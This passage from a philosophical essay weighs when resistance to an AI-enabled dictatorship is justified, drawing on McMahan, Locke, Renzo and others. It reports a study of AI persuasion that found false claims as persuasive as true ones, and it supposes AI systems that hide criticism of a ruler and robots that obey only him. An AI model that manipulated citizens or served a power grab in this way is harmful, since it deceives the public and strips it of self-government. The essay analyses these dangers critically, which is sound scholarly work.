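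The number of oppressors also matters. About 650 Argentine soldiers and sailors died in the Falklands War of 1982, which restored British rule over some 1,800 islanders. McMahan thinks those deaths may have been proportionate, but that killing 100,000 Argentines for the same purpose would not have been. One reason is that each soldier's share of responsibility for the wrong shrinks as the army grows. An AI dictatorship could reverse this effect, because if machines replaced a large police force, the ruler and a few aides would bear most of the responsibility for oppressing millions. Destroying a machine also does not kill its operator, if it has one, since that person may be far away.

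Many people would still help the regime in small ways, and most of them would not be liable to be killed. McMahan suggests that killing such a person can sometimes be justified partly by his liability to some harm and partly by the much greater harm it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that death counts as 100 units of harm and a guard's conduct makes him liable to 70. The other 30 are justified only if they prevent something much worse. A revolution that killed 1,000 such guards would have to prevent far more than 30,000 units of harm, and more still if it also killed bystanders. Even a good cause can therefore justify killing only a limited number of people.

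#### The threat behind the regime

A second reply is that a regime may respond with violence when people exercise their rights. If soldiers shoot at citizens for holding a forbidden election, the regime has turned a dispute about voting into a threat to life. Christopher Finlay argues that a government that backs its rule with threats of violence is responsible for this escalation, and that its victims may fight back.

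McMahan once made a similar argument about a robber who threatens to kill someone for a trivial sum. Any mild resistance might provoke the robber to shoot, so McMahan suggested that the victim might be allowed to kill first. He now thinks he was probably wrong, because the victim could hand over ten dollars. But he still thinks an armed robber is liable to more harm than a thief who snatches a purse and runs. By the same reasoning, a regime's standing threat of force makes its leaders liable to more harm but does not by itself justify killing them.

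The argument is also weaker against the most advanced AI dictatorship. If the regime can always stop a forbidden election by locking a door or blocking a bank account, it may never need to threaten anyone's life. Kapelner points out that if people had to wait for violence before fighting back, they could never resist such a regime.

#### Responsibility

Kapelner answers with the example of Bob, who never hits or threatens his girlfriend Abigail. But he controls her money, car keys and passwords, and he has persuaded her friends and the authorities not to help her. Kapelner thinks that if killing Bob were her only way out, doing so would not wrong him, even though he has never threatened her life.

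Kapelner then adds Caroline, whom Bob has manipulated and pressured into running these controls for him. Abigail may not kill Caroline, even to free herself. Bob and Caroline both help to take away Abigail's freedom, so the amount of harm cannot explain the difference. Kapelner argues that the difference is that Bob chose freely. Someone responsible for a serious wrong may be liable to more harm than he inflicts, and by this reasoning a non-violent dictator could be liable to armed attack.

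The example is more persuasive the more a ruler interferes in daily life. Bob controls nearly everything Abigail does, whereas the citizens of a bloodless dictatorship might choose their own jobs and friends. Kapelner replies that governments shape these choices too, through labour law, taxes and rules about public places. That is true, but someone who lives well under laws she had no part in making is still better off than Abigail.

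Even if Kapelner is right, he has answered only one objection to revolution, that it would wrong the oppressors. He says revolution could still be unjustified because other people would die or because it is unlikely to succeed.

#### Equal status

Mattias Iser argues that a regime which violates its citizens' rights on a large scale also denies their equal moral status, and that this separate wrong adds to the case for replacing the regime. This helps explain what is wrong with a kind dictator. A citizen may have a good house and excellent doctors, but the ruler has still decided that her opinion about how she should live does not count.

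It is harder to say how much killing this wrong could justify. Swiss women were safe and fairly prosperous in the 1960s but could not vote in national elections. Few people would say they would have been justified in killing to get the vote. But they could campaign for it, and male voters eventually granted it in a referendum. Because violence was unnecessary, the example does not show what would have been justified if men had made peaceful change impossible.

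#### People who do not want a revolution

Jonathan Parry's argument makes armed revolution harder to justify. He holds that a person's interest counts in favour of violence only if that person consents to force on its behalf. If ten million people have lost their freedom but nine million of them do not want anyone to fight for it, rebels cannot count the loss to those nine million. This is a serious problem for rebels in a bloodless dictatorship, where most people may be content.

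The ruler might have produced that contentment by controlling the news and the advice people get from AI systems. It would be strange if manipulating his victims well enough made it wrong to overthrow him. Still, the rebels cannot assume that everyone would agree with them if better informed, because that would repeat the dictator's mistake of deciding for other people.

Norman and Rodin therefore go too far if they mean that no loss of political rights could ever make an oppressor liable to lethal force. Their position is much stronger as an objection to civil war, which would kill innocent people in a country where the government is killing almost no one. It is far easier to justify ending a bloodless dictatorship by unarmed means, or by disabling machines that only enforce its orders.

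### Would it matter if the regime were permanent?

Dictators grow old and die, and their successors sometimes rule less harshly. Spain began its transition to democracy soon after Francisco Franco died in 1975. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, expects ageing and death to remove some of today's rulers, but fears that AI could make tyranny endless by detecting any organised opposition. If AI systems would serve whichever successor the ruler chose, waiting for him to die would no longer be an alternative to revolution.

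A permanent regime also does more harm to each person, because losing the vote for life is worse than losing it for four years. McMahan compares the loss of self-government to an intruder who moves into someone's home and gives orders indefinitely. He finds it plausible that the victim would be justified in killing the intruder if nothing else would work. But he points out that a foreign government's control is easier to bear, because it can control a country without putting a stranger in anyone's home. AI that watched people in their homes would make the two cases more alike.

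A regime that lasts longer than a lifetime has more victims, but the loss to each of them is no worse. On McMahan's account, the number of victims matters only if each one suffers a serious enough harm. Future generations also raise what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Under a different history, different people would have met and had children, so people born under the regime might never have existed without it. If their lives are good, it is hard to say that the regime has made them worse off.

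The strongest reason to think permanence matters is that a kind ruler may not stay kind. Locke argued that victims may kill a robber who uses force to get them into his power, because someone who would take their liberty might go on to take everything else. McMahan thinks this does not apply to every aggressor. Argentina's generals, for example, would have had good reason not to mistreat the Falkland Islanders while the world was watching. A dictator who needed nobody's approval would have less reason for restraint. If there were only a 1% chance each year, independent of other years, that he or a successor would turn to mass killing, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 63%.

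Finlay argues that citizens need not wait for killing to start if it is likely enough to happen. Kapelner avoids this argument by assuming that the regime will remain non-violent. A regime could remain non-violent for ten years, but it is much harder to believe that every ruler would do so over several centuries.

However, nobody can be sure that a regime will last forever. In 1980 few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse within 12 years. Rebels who went to war against a supposedly permanent regime might kill thousands of people to remove one that was about to fall. If the regime really were permanent, a revolution would fail by definition. Permanence is therefore a better argument for stopping a regime from entrenching itself than for revolting once it has.

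### A better cause and worse odds

As a tyranny grows stronger, its victims have more reason to overthrow it and less chance of succeeding. AI could make this dilemma much worse. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, armed revolution might be the only method left, but the revolutionaries would have to defeat those machines.

The less likely a revolution is to succeed, the more deaths there are for each success. Suppose each attempt would kill 10,000 people. With an even chance of success, an average of 20,000 people would die for every revolution that succeeded. With a one in a hundred chance, the average would be a million.

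A ruler could also deliberately make resistance more harmful, for example by running the hospitals on the same computers that control his police. Nobody could then shut down the police system without endangering patients. The political theorist Michael Walzer has argued that an aggressor cannot make self-defence morally impossible in this way, and that the aggressor is responsible for the deaths of people he uses as shields. McMahan disagrees. He thinks that a man may not save himself from a flood by killing several innocent people, and that the same is true if a wrongdoer has caused the danger. On this view, a ruler who tied enough innocent lives to his own survival could make it wrong to overthrow him by force. This result is disturbing, but it gives the patients the protection they deserve.

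People can sometimes be justified in resisting without hope of winning. In April 1943 a few hundred Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto attacked German forces who had come to deport its remaining inhabitants. They knew they could not defeat the German army, and they held out for nearly four weeks. They were right to fight, because the Germans meant to kill them even if they surrendered. People in a bloodless dictatorship have far more to lose from a hopeless revolt.

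McMahan considers a less desperate case. In 416 BC Athens demanded that the island of Melos submit to its rule. The islanders refused, and Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children. McMahan doubts that fighting would have been wrong if all the Melians had voted for it, knowing that they would probably die, since people may risk their own lives for their community. But the children could not consent, and in any real population some adults would prefer to submit. Harm to those people counts fully against resistance. Because nobody can separate them from the willing during a war, McMahan suggests giving less weight to harm to the whole population when support for fighting is stronger, but always giving it some weight.

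Hopeless resistance is therefore easiest to justify when the people who choose it bear most of the risk. Hans and Sophie Scholl, students in Munich, distributed leaflets against Hitler and were guillotined in February 1943. They had almost no chance of bringing down the government, but they did not start a war in which strangers would die. People who hide a regime's victims can succeed without defeating it. Bertram fears that AI could make even this kind of resistance hopeless, because heating and electricity readings could reveal that extra people were living in a basement.

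Predictions about whether resistance will succeed are often wrong. In February 2022, many Western officials expected Russia to capture Kyiv within days. *Against the Odds*, an essay on Ukraine's resistance, argues that fighting with poor prospects is not wrong in principle, but that the deaths of soldiers and civilians must be weighed in the decision. However, Ukraine had an army and foreign suppliers, so its success in holding Kyiv gives little reason to think that unarmed citizens could succeed against a fully automated police force.

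### Limits on whom a revolution may harm

The strictest limit on rebels, even those with a just cause, is that they may not deliberately attack innocent bystanders. The philosopher Cécile Fabre allows an exception only to prevent a much greater number of equally grave violations. She says that the loss of collective self-government is not enough, which rules out terrorism in a bloodless dictatorship.

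Even an exception for catastrophes is dangerous, because the rebels would have to judge for themselves whether they faced one. Frightened and angry people can easily convince themselves that they face a catastrophe. The ruler might also respond to a rebellion by abandoning whatever limits he still observed.

Bystanders also have some protection against being forced to join a rebellion. Buchanan thinks that a revolutionary movement may sometimes conscript people, as states do in wartime, if its cause is just, it could not succeed without conscription and it shares the burden fairly. He would not allow rebels to force anyone into a hopeless fight, so resistance must rely on volunteers when the odds are worst.

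People who help the regime in small ways are a harder case. Finlay argues that some civilians are partly responsible for oppression and may be liable to harm when nothing else would work. This could justify far too much harm. It would be hard to show that a farmer who sells food to the secret police, or a mechanic who repairs their cars, deserves to die for it. In an AI dictatorship, almost anyone who paid taxes or supplied data could be said to contribute.

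Kapelner's example of Caroline is a better guide. A clerk who processes travel bans because she would otherwise lose her home is as much a victim as the people she bans. An official who had good alternatives but volunteered for the work to advance his career is more responsible, but that alone does not make killing him necessary or proportionate. Rebels often cannot tell the two apart, especially where people hide their real opinions. If rebels kill someone they reasonably but wrongly believed to be responsible, Kapelner thinks they have done wrong but may have an excuse, and that they owe the person's family an apology and compensation.

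A ruler could try to exploit this rule by dividing the work among so many coerced or ignorant people that nobody was responsible enough to be liable. Kapelner admits that his view would then forbid citizens to kill to free themselves, and he accepts this because he thinks one group of victims may not kill another. If machines replaced those people, the ruler would lose his human shield and be more clearly responsible. He would still be owed a trial once he had lost power, since killing him would no longer protect anyone.

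## Who may decide that resistance is justified?

Even a revolution with a just cause endangers people who never chose to take part. In May 1942, agents of the Czechoslovak government in exile attacked Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi ruler of the Czech lands, and he died about a week later. Resistance leaders in the country had asked London to call off the attack because they expected terrible reprisals. The Germans then destroyed the village of Lidice, shot its men and murdered most of its children. Few people doubt that Heydrich was a legitimate target, but it is much harder to say who had the right to accept the risk of reprisals on the villagers' behalf.

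Who decides matters more when an act of resistance puts more people at risk. Someone who resigns from the secret police mostly endangers herself and needs nobody's permission, but an armed revolt can bring reprisals, hunger or civil war on everyone.

In ordinary politics, people elect those who act for them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an oppressive regime is unlikely to allow such a vote, so revolutions typically begin with a small minority that claims to act for the people. On one view, the minority may lead if it is committed to the common good and acts effectively to achieve it. The encyclopedia objects that wanting what is good for someone does not give anyone authority over her. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help her greatly.

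### Does a minority need the majority's agreement?

Locke thought that the majority must decide. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan sets out Locke's reasoning in *Rights and Revolution* (2024). People who join a political society permanently give up their natural power to judge and punish wrongs, and the society makes its decisions by majority vote. So if most citizens do not think the government is a tyranny, the rest must not revolt, even if it is one.

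Massimo Renzo, in *Revolution and Intervention*, reaches a similar conclusion from the value of self-government. He discusses "ordinary oppression", meaning serious abuses that fall short of mass killing, such as the imprisonment of tens of thousands of Egyptians after the 2013 coup. Renzo thinks a group that starts a revolution against such a regime needs the consent of the rest of the community or, if it cannot ask them, good reason to presume they would agree. Without either, the group is in much the same position as a foreign army that invades to free people who have not asked for help.

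Sreenivasan replies that majority rule has moral force only under certain conditions, which a tyranny may destroy. He distinguishes a liberty to revolt from permission to revolt. Citizens have the liberty once they no longer have a duty to leave the government in place. To have permission, they must also meet the other conditions for a just revolution, such as a reasonable chance of success. He claims that the majority cannot always veto the liberty.

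His conditions include that officials count every valid vote, that all adults can vote, and that there is no slavery. In 1860, about a third of the people in the American slave states were slaves. If the free majority had voted that the government was not a tyranny, the result would have given the slaves no reason to accept it.

His other conditions are freedom of speech, of the press and of association. A majority's opinion must carry great moral weight to stop people from resisting a real tyranny, and it cannot carry that weight if citizens could not find out what the government was doing. Sreenivasan concludes that where these freedoms are largely missing, majority support for the government cannot take away anyone's liberty to revolt.

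This is a convincing reply to Locke, but it assumes that the minority is right about the tyranny. It shows that people who are right do not always need the majority to agree, but it does not explain how a group can tell that it is right. Sreenivasan accepts that real disputes may call for extra procedural safeguards but does not say what they should be.

In his view, foreign states also may not intervene in cases of ordinary oppression unless the majority authorises it, so a minority that can win only with foreign military help still needs the majority's agreement. This would apply to many rebels against an AI dictatorship, since few groups could defeat an automated army alone.

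### When most people support the dictator

Suppose an honest, secret poll finds that 80% of citizens want their ruler to stay. No law forbids criticism. But AI systems choose the news people see and answer their political questions, and the ruler has ordered the companies that run them to hide his failures.

Locke's rule protects this ruler. Sreenivasan's conditions are harder to apply here than if the ruler had closed the newspapers, because critics may still publish. But Sreenivasan values a free press partly because it keeps the majority informed, and critics' articles can't do that if nobody can find them. It is hard to say how much hiding would release a minority from respecting elections. Voters in every democracy read partisan newspapers and use apps that choose their news for them, and few people would say that this is enough.

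Renzo's theory may protect the ruler less than his consent rule suggests. On foreign intervention, he argues that a community can govern itself only if its members have real options and are free from coercion and manipulation. Without these conditions, intervention does not override a decision by the community. The same reasoning seems to apply to rebellion at home. If citizens support the ruler under coercion or manipulation, or without real options, their support would not count as refusing consent to the rebellion.

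However, Renzo does not think outsiders may ignore what such people want. Choices they made while free still matter. If a country rejected foreign air raids when it could decide for itself, that remains a reason not to bomb it later. Rebels could look for similar evidence. For example, a people that freely adopted term limits probably did not want a president for life. This evidence weakens as the regime ages, because after 50 years most citizens would never have made a free political choice.

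Renzo also argues that people who share responsibility for human-rights violations lose their say over whether outsiders may stop those violations. He includes people who could have opposed the abuses without taking on an unreasonable burden but did not. It is fair to disregard a torturer's objection to a rescue, but the rule would be dangerous if rebels applied it, because they could dismiss all the ruler's supporters as accomplices and then claim that everyone whose opinion counts agrees with them.

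### How far can AI change people's minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held nearly 19,000 conversations. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

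The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

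AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders made more false claims. A ruler's AI might therefore persuade people without a good case.

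Still, the study does not show that a ruler could manipulate an entire population. Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

The average shift was 12.9 points, but AI did not convert everyone. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it a few minutes after talking to AI. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long text conversation. They discussed particular policies, not whether to keep a ruler for life, and could read whatever they liked afterwards.

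A dictator's AI could talk to people every day for years and hide opposing views. Nobody has tested the effect of that, and it might be much larger. But people might distrust a system they knew the ruler controlled. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, but a label saying that they came from the dictator might. Human propaganda has failed before. Orbán lost even though his allies had controlled much of Hungary's media for years.

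### The opposite danger

Any defeated faction can claim that the majority has been deceived. Some revolutionaries say the majority suffers from "false consciousness", a failure to see its own oppression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that tyrannies use schools and the media to produce such ignorance. It also describes how revolutionaries have tried to end that ignorance with violence, for example by attacking police officers or provoking the government into brutality.

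The Red Brigades, an armed left-wing group in Italy, claimed to fight for the working class, but Italian workers could judge their own interests and vote in free elections. In January 1979 the group murdered Guido Rossa, a Communist steelworker in Genoa who had reported a colleague for distributing its leaflets. Huge crowds, many of them workers, attended his funeral.

People on the right make the same mistake. In January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro stormed Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. Many believed that fraud had cost him the election and wanted the army to step in, although the defence ministry's own report on the voting system had not identified any fraud.

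Even careful groups would start unjustified revolts if enough of them judged for themselves. Suppose that 20 groups independently examine a government that is not a tyranny, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one acts by mistake is about 64%. When any group can act alone, the most mistaken one can decide for everybody, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the "unilateralist's curse".

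Real groups talk to one another and read the same news, so their errors are not independent. This could make mistaken revolts rarer but larger. If all 20 groups relied on the same source, and it misled them 5% of the time, the chance of a mistake would fall to 5%, but all 20 would make it together. A convincing AI-generated video could cause such a mistake.

Requiring a second opinion would make mistaken revolts less likely. Suppose each group acts only if a separate body agrees, and that body has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Each group's chance of a mistaken revolt falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 revolts by mistake falls to about 5%. But the requirement also makes it easier to miss a real tyranny. If the group and the second body would each recognize one 80% of the time, both would do so only 64% of the time. The second body must also be one that the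 ruler has not captured or frightened into silence.

### Three ways to authorise resistance

Philosophers and lawmakers have proposed several alternatives to a majority vote.

| Source of authority | Who decides | How others can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lower officials | Regional leaders, legislators or others who already hold public office | Colleagues can refuse to agree, and voters can remove them if elections continue |
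| A right to resist in the constitution | Its drafters set the conditions, and citizens or named officials decide when those conditions exist | Others can compare events with the text, and a court can judge the case if courts survive |
| The right to defend others | Anyone who sees a serious wrong that force could stop | Witnesses can dispute the facts, and an independent court can try the defender |

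#### Lower officials

The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez held in the early 17th century that only "lesser magistrates", meaning subordinate officials, had authority to try to overthrow the ruler. John Calvin had taken a similar view in the previous century, telling private citizens to obey even bad rulers but saying that officials whose job was to restrain kings had a duty to do so. In 1581 the States General, an assembly of the rebellious Dutch provinces, formally renounced Philip II of Spain and published its reasons.

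Officials have to persuade one another before they act, and they may already have the organisation to keep order afterwards. But a whole assembly can be wrong, as when elected conventions in the American South voted in 1860 and 1861 to leave the Union to protect slavery. They were trying to leave the country rather than overthrow its government, but they claimed their authority in much the same way as officials who lead resistance.

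The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people elected before an oppressive regime took over can also have a claim to lead a revolution. After Myanmar's coup in February 2021, lawmakers elected the previous November helped form a rival government, which called for an armed uprising that September. Such a mandate expires, and theirs was for five years. An AI dictatorship could outlast everyone who had won a free election. If AI had also replaced regional officials, there might be no lesser magistrates left to decide whether resistance is justified.

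#### Permission in the constitution

A constitution can authorise resistance while people are still free to debate it. In *When to Overthrow your Government*, Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg (2013) examined every national constitution written since 1781 and found that about a fifth of those in force at the time of the study contained a right to resist. New democracies often adopted this right to warn future rulers and remind citizens of their collective power. But some coup leaders, especially in Latin America, adopted it to excuse the coups they had already carried out.

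Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law gives citizens a right to resist and leaves each of them to judge whether its conditions are met. Parliament added it in 1968, along with new emergency powers for the government. A court could decide whether a resister had been right if the constitution survived an attempt to overthrow it. But if the plotters won, their judges would be unlikely to accept the right to resist as a defence, so resisters could not rely on the article to protect them. It can still serve as a warning to plotters and reassure citizens.

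Benin's constitution, quoted in *When to Overthrow Your Government* on the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect, is more specific. After a coup, it gives members of constitutional bodies the right and duty to restore the legitimate order, using existing defence agreements with other countries if necessary. It also tells ordinary citizens to disobey and organise against the illegitimate authority. In December 2025, soldiers announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. His government asked Nigeria for help, and Nigerian forces helped defeat the soldiers. The clause would be much harder to apply to a gradual takeover.

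An institution with sole authority to decide when resistance is justified could abuse that authority, although having a single judge would be simpler. A Turkish law made the army responsible for protecting the republic, and the generals who seized power in 1980 used it to justify their coup. Parliament narrowed the law in 2013. A similar law that put an AI company or a security agency in charge of detecting tyranny would give that company or agency an excuse to seize power.

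#### Defending other people

In *When All Else Fails* (2018), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that government officials have no special immunity from defensive force. If a bystander may pull a civilian off an innocent man he is choking, she may do the same when the attacker is a police officer. She does not need majority approval, because the victim's right to live does not depend on how many people support it.

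The main objection is that officials often know things a passer-by does not. The man on the ground may have just tried to stab someone. If people interfered whenever an arrest looked wrong to them, they would injure innocent officers and free dangerous suspects. A defender of Brennan can reply that a passer-by might also misunderstand a fight between two civilians, and that in both cases she needs good evidence before she uses force.

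This reply works best for immediate and visible violence. A secret risk score may ruin someone's life, but a bystander cannot tell from a screen whether it is wrong. Brennan's principle also applies more clearly to stopping a particular injustice than to replacing a government. Being permitted to protect a victim from an officer does not give someone the authority to start a war that endangers a million people.

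### What evidence should count?

Resisters should rely on evidence that other people can check, which also helps people to act together. Ginsburg and colleagues explain this with a model of one ruler and two citizens. If only one citizen thinks the ruler has broken the constitution and protests, the ruler can arrest her. If both recognise the same violation and protest together, they can stop him. A court ruling can give them a shared signal. The table lists other signals that could help people judge whether an AI dictatorship is taking shape.

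| Public evidence | Why it matters | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The government cancels an election or keeps postponing it. | Voters can no longer remove the ruler. | A war or disaster makes voting impossible, and the opposition agrees to a delay. |
| The government defies a final court ruling that limits its power. | The law no longer restrains the ruler. | The ruling is unclear, or officials need time to carry it out. |
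| The announced result contradicts tally sheets from many polling stations. | The ruler may have lost the election. | Someone has forged or misread the sheets. |
| Security forces, human or automated, stop the legislature from meeting. | Lawmakers cannot use their powers against the ruler. | There is a real danger in the building, and lawmakers can meet elsewhere. |
| Leaked orders or independent tests show that AI systems hide criticism of the ruler. | His popularity may depend on deception. | The system is biased by accident, and the government lets outsiders correct it. |

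One item would rarely be enough to justify violence. Ukraine, for example, forbids national elections under martial law, and its parliament repeatedly extended martial law after Russia's 2022 invasion, with votes from opposition parties. Postponing elections in this way is very different from a ruler cancelling an election he expects to lose. An armed revolt should also require stronger evidence than a strike, because it risks more of other people's lives.

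A government may be dangerous even when there is no evidence against it, because a court the ruler controls will not rule against him and a surveillance state can stop anyone from collecting tally sheets. Waiting for clearer evidence can also give a ruler time to make himself impossible to remove.

Popular support is the hardest evidence to interpret. A ruler who claimed to have it could let his critics reach voters freely for several months before an honestly counted election. If he refused, he could no longer cite that support as evidence that the rebels were wrong, because he had not let anyone test it. His refusal would not prove, however, that AI had deceived his supporters.

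Even very good evidence against a ruler does not give rebels a right to govern in his place. In March 1952 Fulgencio Batista seized power in Cuba and cancelled an election due that June. At his 1953 trial for an armed attack on Batista's forces, Fidel Castro cited the right to resist in Cuba's constitution. Castro took power in 1959 and never held a competitive national election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the condition that rebels without prior authority may lead only if they lay the foundations for a legitimate government. Castro failed to meet this condition. Rebels who captured a dictator's AI systems would find it even harder to meet, because they too could rule without the public's cooperation.

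## May citizens act before a dictatorship is complete?

The clearest evidence of an AI dictatorship may appear only after resistance has become hopeless. Suppose a president has ordered 50,000 police robots that will obey only him, and they will arrive in six months. He has not cancelled an election or defied a court, so opponents who rise up now may be attacking a government that means no harm. But if they wait until he misuses the robots, the robots will already have replaced the human police who might have refused his orders.

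### The argument from a closing window

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke wrote that telling people they may act like free men once their chains are on mocks them. He concluded that people facing tyranny "have not only a right to get out of it, but to prevent it".

Locke allowed people to resist before a tyranny was complete, but only if a long train of abuses gave "manifest evidence" of the ruler's plan. He compared them to passengers whose captain always returns to a course for Algiers, a port notorious in Locke's day for its slave market, after storms or leaks force him off it. The passengers need not wait until they can see the harbour before they resist.

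The abuses Locke lists, such as bribing representatives, are things a ruler has already done. Locke's right of prevention therefore covers a tyranny that has begun but is not yet secure. It is much less clear that the right covers a ruler who has only acquired the means to become a tyrant. The president who ordered the robots is somewhere between the two. If he had ignored a court ruling to make them answerable to parliament, he would look more like the captain.

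Some writers on AI have added a deadline to Locke's argument. They expect that whoever controls a sufficiently advanced AI system will be able to defeat any army, so a legislature could not force them to hand it over. Elections might continue, but only because the people in control allowed them. Citizens would therefore have to secure any checks on such systems while the government still needs their work and obedience.

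This conclusion depends on AI advancing quickly and staying in few hands. Critics also point out that democracies have survived dangerous monopolies before. Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and neither the scientists who built them nor the generals who held them used them to take over the country. This is somewhat reassuring, but AI could help someone govern in ways a bomb can't, such as by finding dissidents or replacing a ministry's staff.

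Another objection is that rebels have won without overwhelming numbers. Those in America, France and Russia began with neither overwhelming numbers nor better weapons, and they often won because they were organised and determined while the other side hesitated. Supporters of the argument sometimes say that revolutions used to succeed because the people vastly outnumbered the government's forces, and that robots would cancel this advantage. But if organisation and determination mattered more, a regime could still fall even if it had more machines than its opponents had people.

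The history supports the objection but does not reduce the danger. When a crowd attacked the Bastille in July 1789, several thousand royal troops were camped across Paris, and their commanders kept them there partly because they doubted the men would obey. In Petrograd in 1917, most of the garrison either stayed out of the fighting or sided with the Bolsheviks. The rebels were strong enough because so few soldiers fought them, but robots would fight when ordered. Citizens lose their chance to resist when the ruler's forces can no longer hesitate and his opponents can no longer organise, however many people are on each side.

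### Imminent attacks and possible ones

In ordinary self-defence, people may use force only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, not against someone who might attack them next year. A similar rule applies between states. In December 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Lawyers still cite the test set by Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who replied that Britain would have to show an overwhelming need for self-defence that left no time to deliberate.

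An attack on a threat that may never arise is usually called preventive. Most ethicists reject such attacks, partly because the target has not yet done anything that makes him liable to be killed. He may never do so, since people change their minds, lose elections and die. Predictions about distant dangers are also often wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. They found no stockpiles, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

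Preventive attacks can also create the danger they are meant to remove. If citizens may revolt against a president because he might become a dictator, he has a reason to arrest people who might revolt. A president who expected an uprising would also want his robots delivered sooner. Each side's precautions then look to the other like preparations for an attack.

Yet the imminence rule can be too strict. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her in a week. Today he has left a door unlocked, and she can escape only by injuring him. The killing is not imminent, but few people would tell her to wait until the seventh day, when he will be armed and the door locked. This suggests that imminence matters mainly as a sign that no gentler option is left. If someone can know before a threat is imminent that she has her last chance to escape it, she may not have to wait.

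Her case supports the closing-window argument, but it has features that a typical political case lacks. The kidnapper has already wronged her by locking her up, he has announced what he will do, and injuring him would harm nobody else. The political theorist Michael Walzer offers a test for wars that falls between Webster's rule and open-ended prevention. Under his test, a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met this test in June 1967, after Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers, moved its army into the Sinai desert and closed a strait to Israeli ships. Historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack.

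The president's order for robots meets at most two parts of Walzer's test. He is building a dangerous force, and waiting makes him harder to stop, but nothing yet shows what he intends. If he also postponed the election until the month after the robots' delivery, without giving a reason his opponents could check, his intention would be much clearer.

### When is it better to wait?

A simple model shows how the strength of the evidence, the cost of resisting and the speed at which the window is closing affect one another. It uses five quantities:

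- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- L is the loss from a permanent dictatorship.
- C is the cost of resisting.
- s1 is the chance that resistance succeeds now.
- s2 is the chance that it succeeds later.

The model assumes that waiting reveals whether the threat is real, and that later resistance would still be worth its cost.

Citizens who act now pay C even if the alarm is false. If the threat is real and they fail, they also suffer L. Their expected loss is C + p(1 − s1)L. Citizens who wait pay C only if the threat turns out to be real, but they then have a worse chance of success, so their expected loss is p(C + (1 − s2)L). Acting now has the lower expected loss when:

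p > C / (C + L(s1 − s2))

The table sets L at 100 and s1 at 0.5, so that acting now has an even chance of success.

| Situation | C | s2 | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly resistance, window closing slowly | 10 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Costly resistance, window closing fast | 10 | 0.15 | 22% |
| Cheap lawful action, window closing fast | 1 | 0.15 | 3% |

Suppose citizens think there is a 30% chance that the threat is real. If they resist now, which itself causes a loss of 10, their expected loss is 25. If they wait while the opportunity to resist shrinks slowly, their expected loss is 21, so they should wait. If the opportunity is shrinking fast, the expected loss from waiting rises to 28.5, and acting now looks better.

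If resistance will be harder later, a less likely threat can justify acting now. But in this example, harmful resistance is never worthwhile when the threat is less than 20% likely, even if later resistance has no chance of success. Acting now succeeds only half the time, so below 20% it is expected to do more harm than it prevents.

Lawful action, such as lawsuits and votes, does less damage, which lowers the threshold for acting much further. The table optimistically lists its chance of success as 50%, the same as for more damaging resistance. But if its chance were only 25%, the threshold would still be about 9%.

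Besides resisting immediately or doing nothing, people can usually also try lawful action first and resist only if it fails and the threat proves real. Suppose lawful action carries a loss of 1 and resistance a loss of 10, lawful action has a 25% chance of working, and the threat has a 30% chance of being real. Trying lawful action first then has an expected loss of about 22.4, which is lower than that of either waiting or resisting immediately. With this option available, immediate resistance is the best choice only if the threat is more than about 42% likely to be real, up from 22% without it. Urgency is therefore a strong reason to start lawful action early and a much weaker reason to skip it.

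In Belgium, Léon Degrelle's far-right Rex party won 21 of the 202 seats in parliament in 1936. In April 1937, Degrelle stood in a Brussels by-election to show that the country was behind him. The Catholic, Liberal, Socialist and Communist parties supported the prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, who won about 76% of the vote. Rex never recovered its momentum, and Degrelle later fought for Nazi Germany. If the other parties had been wrong about him, they would have lost little more than the chance to run their own candidates.

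Lawful precautions can also do harm. If parliament blocked the president's robots when he had meant no harm, the country might have too few police for a year. But parliament could reverse its decision at the next session, while deaths in an armed revolt would be permanent.

### What the model leaves out

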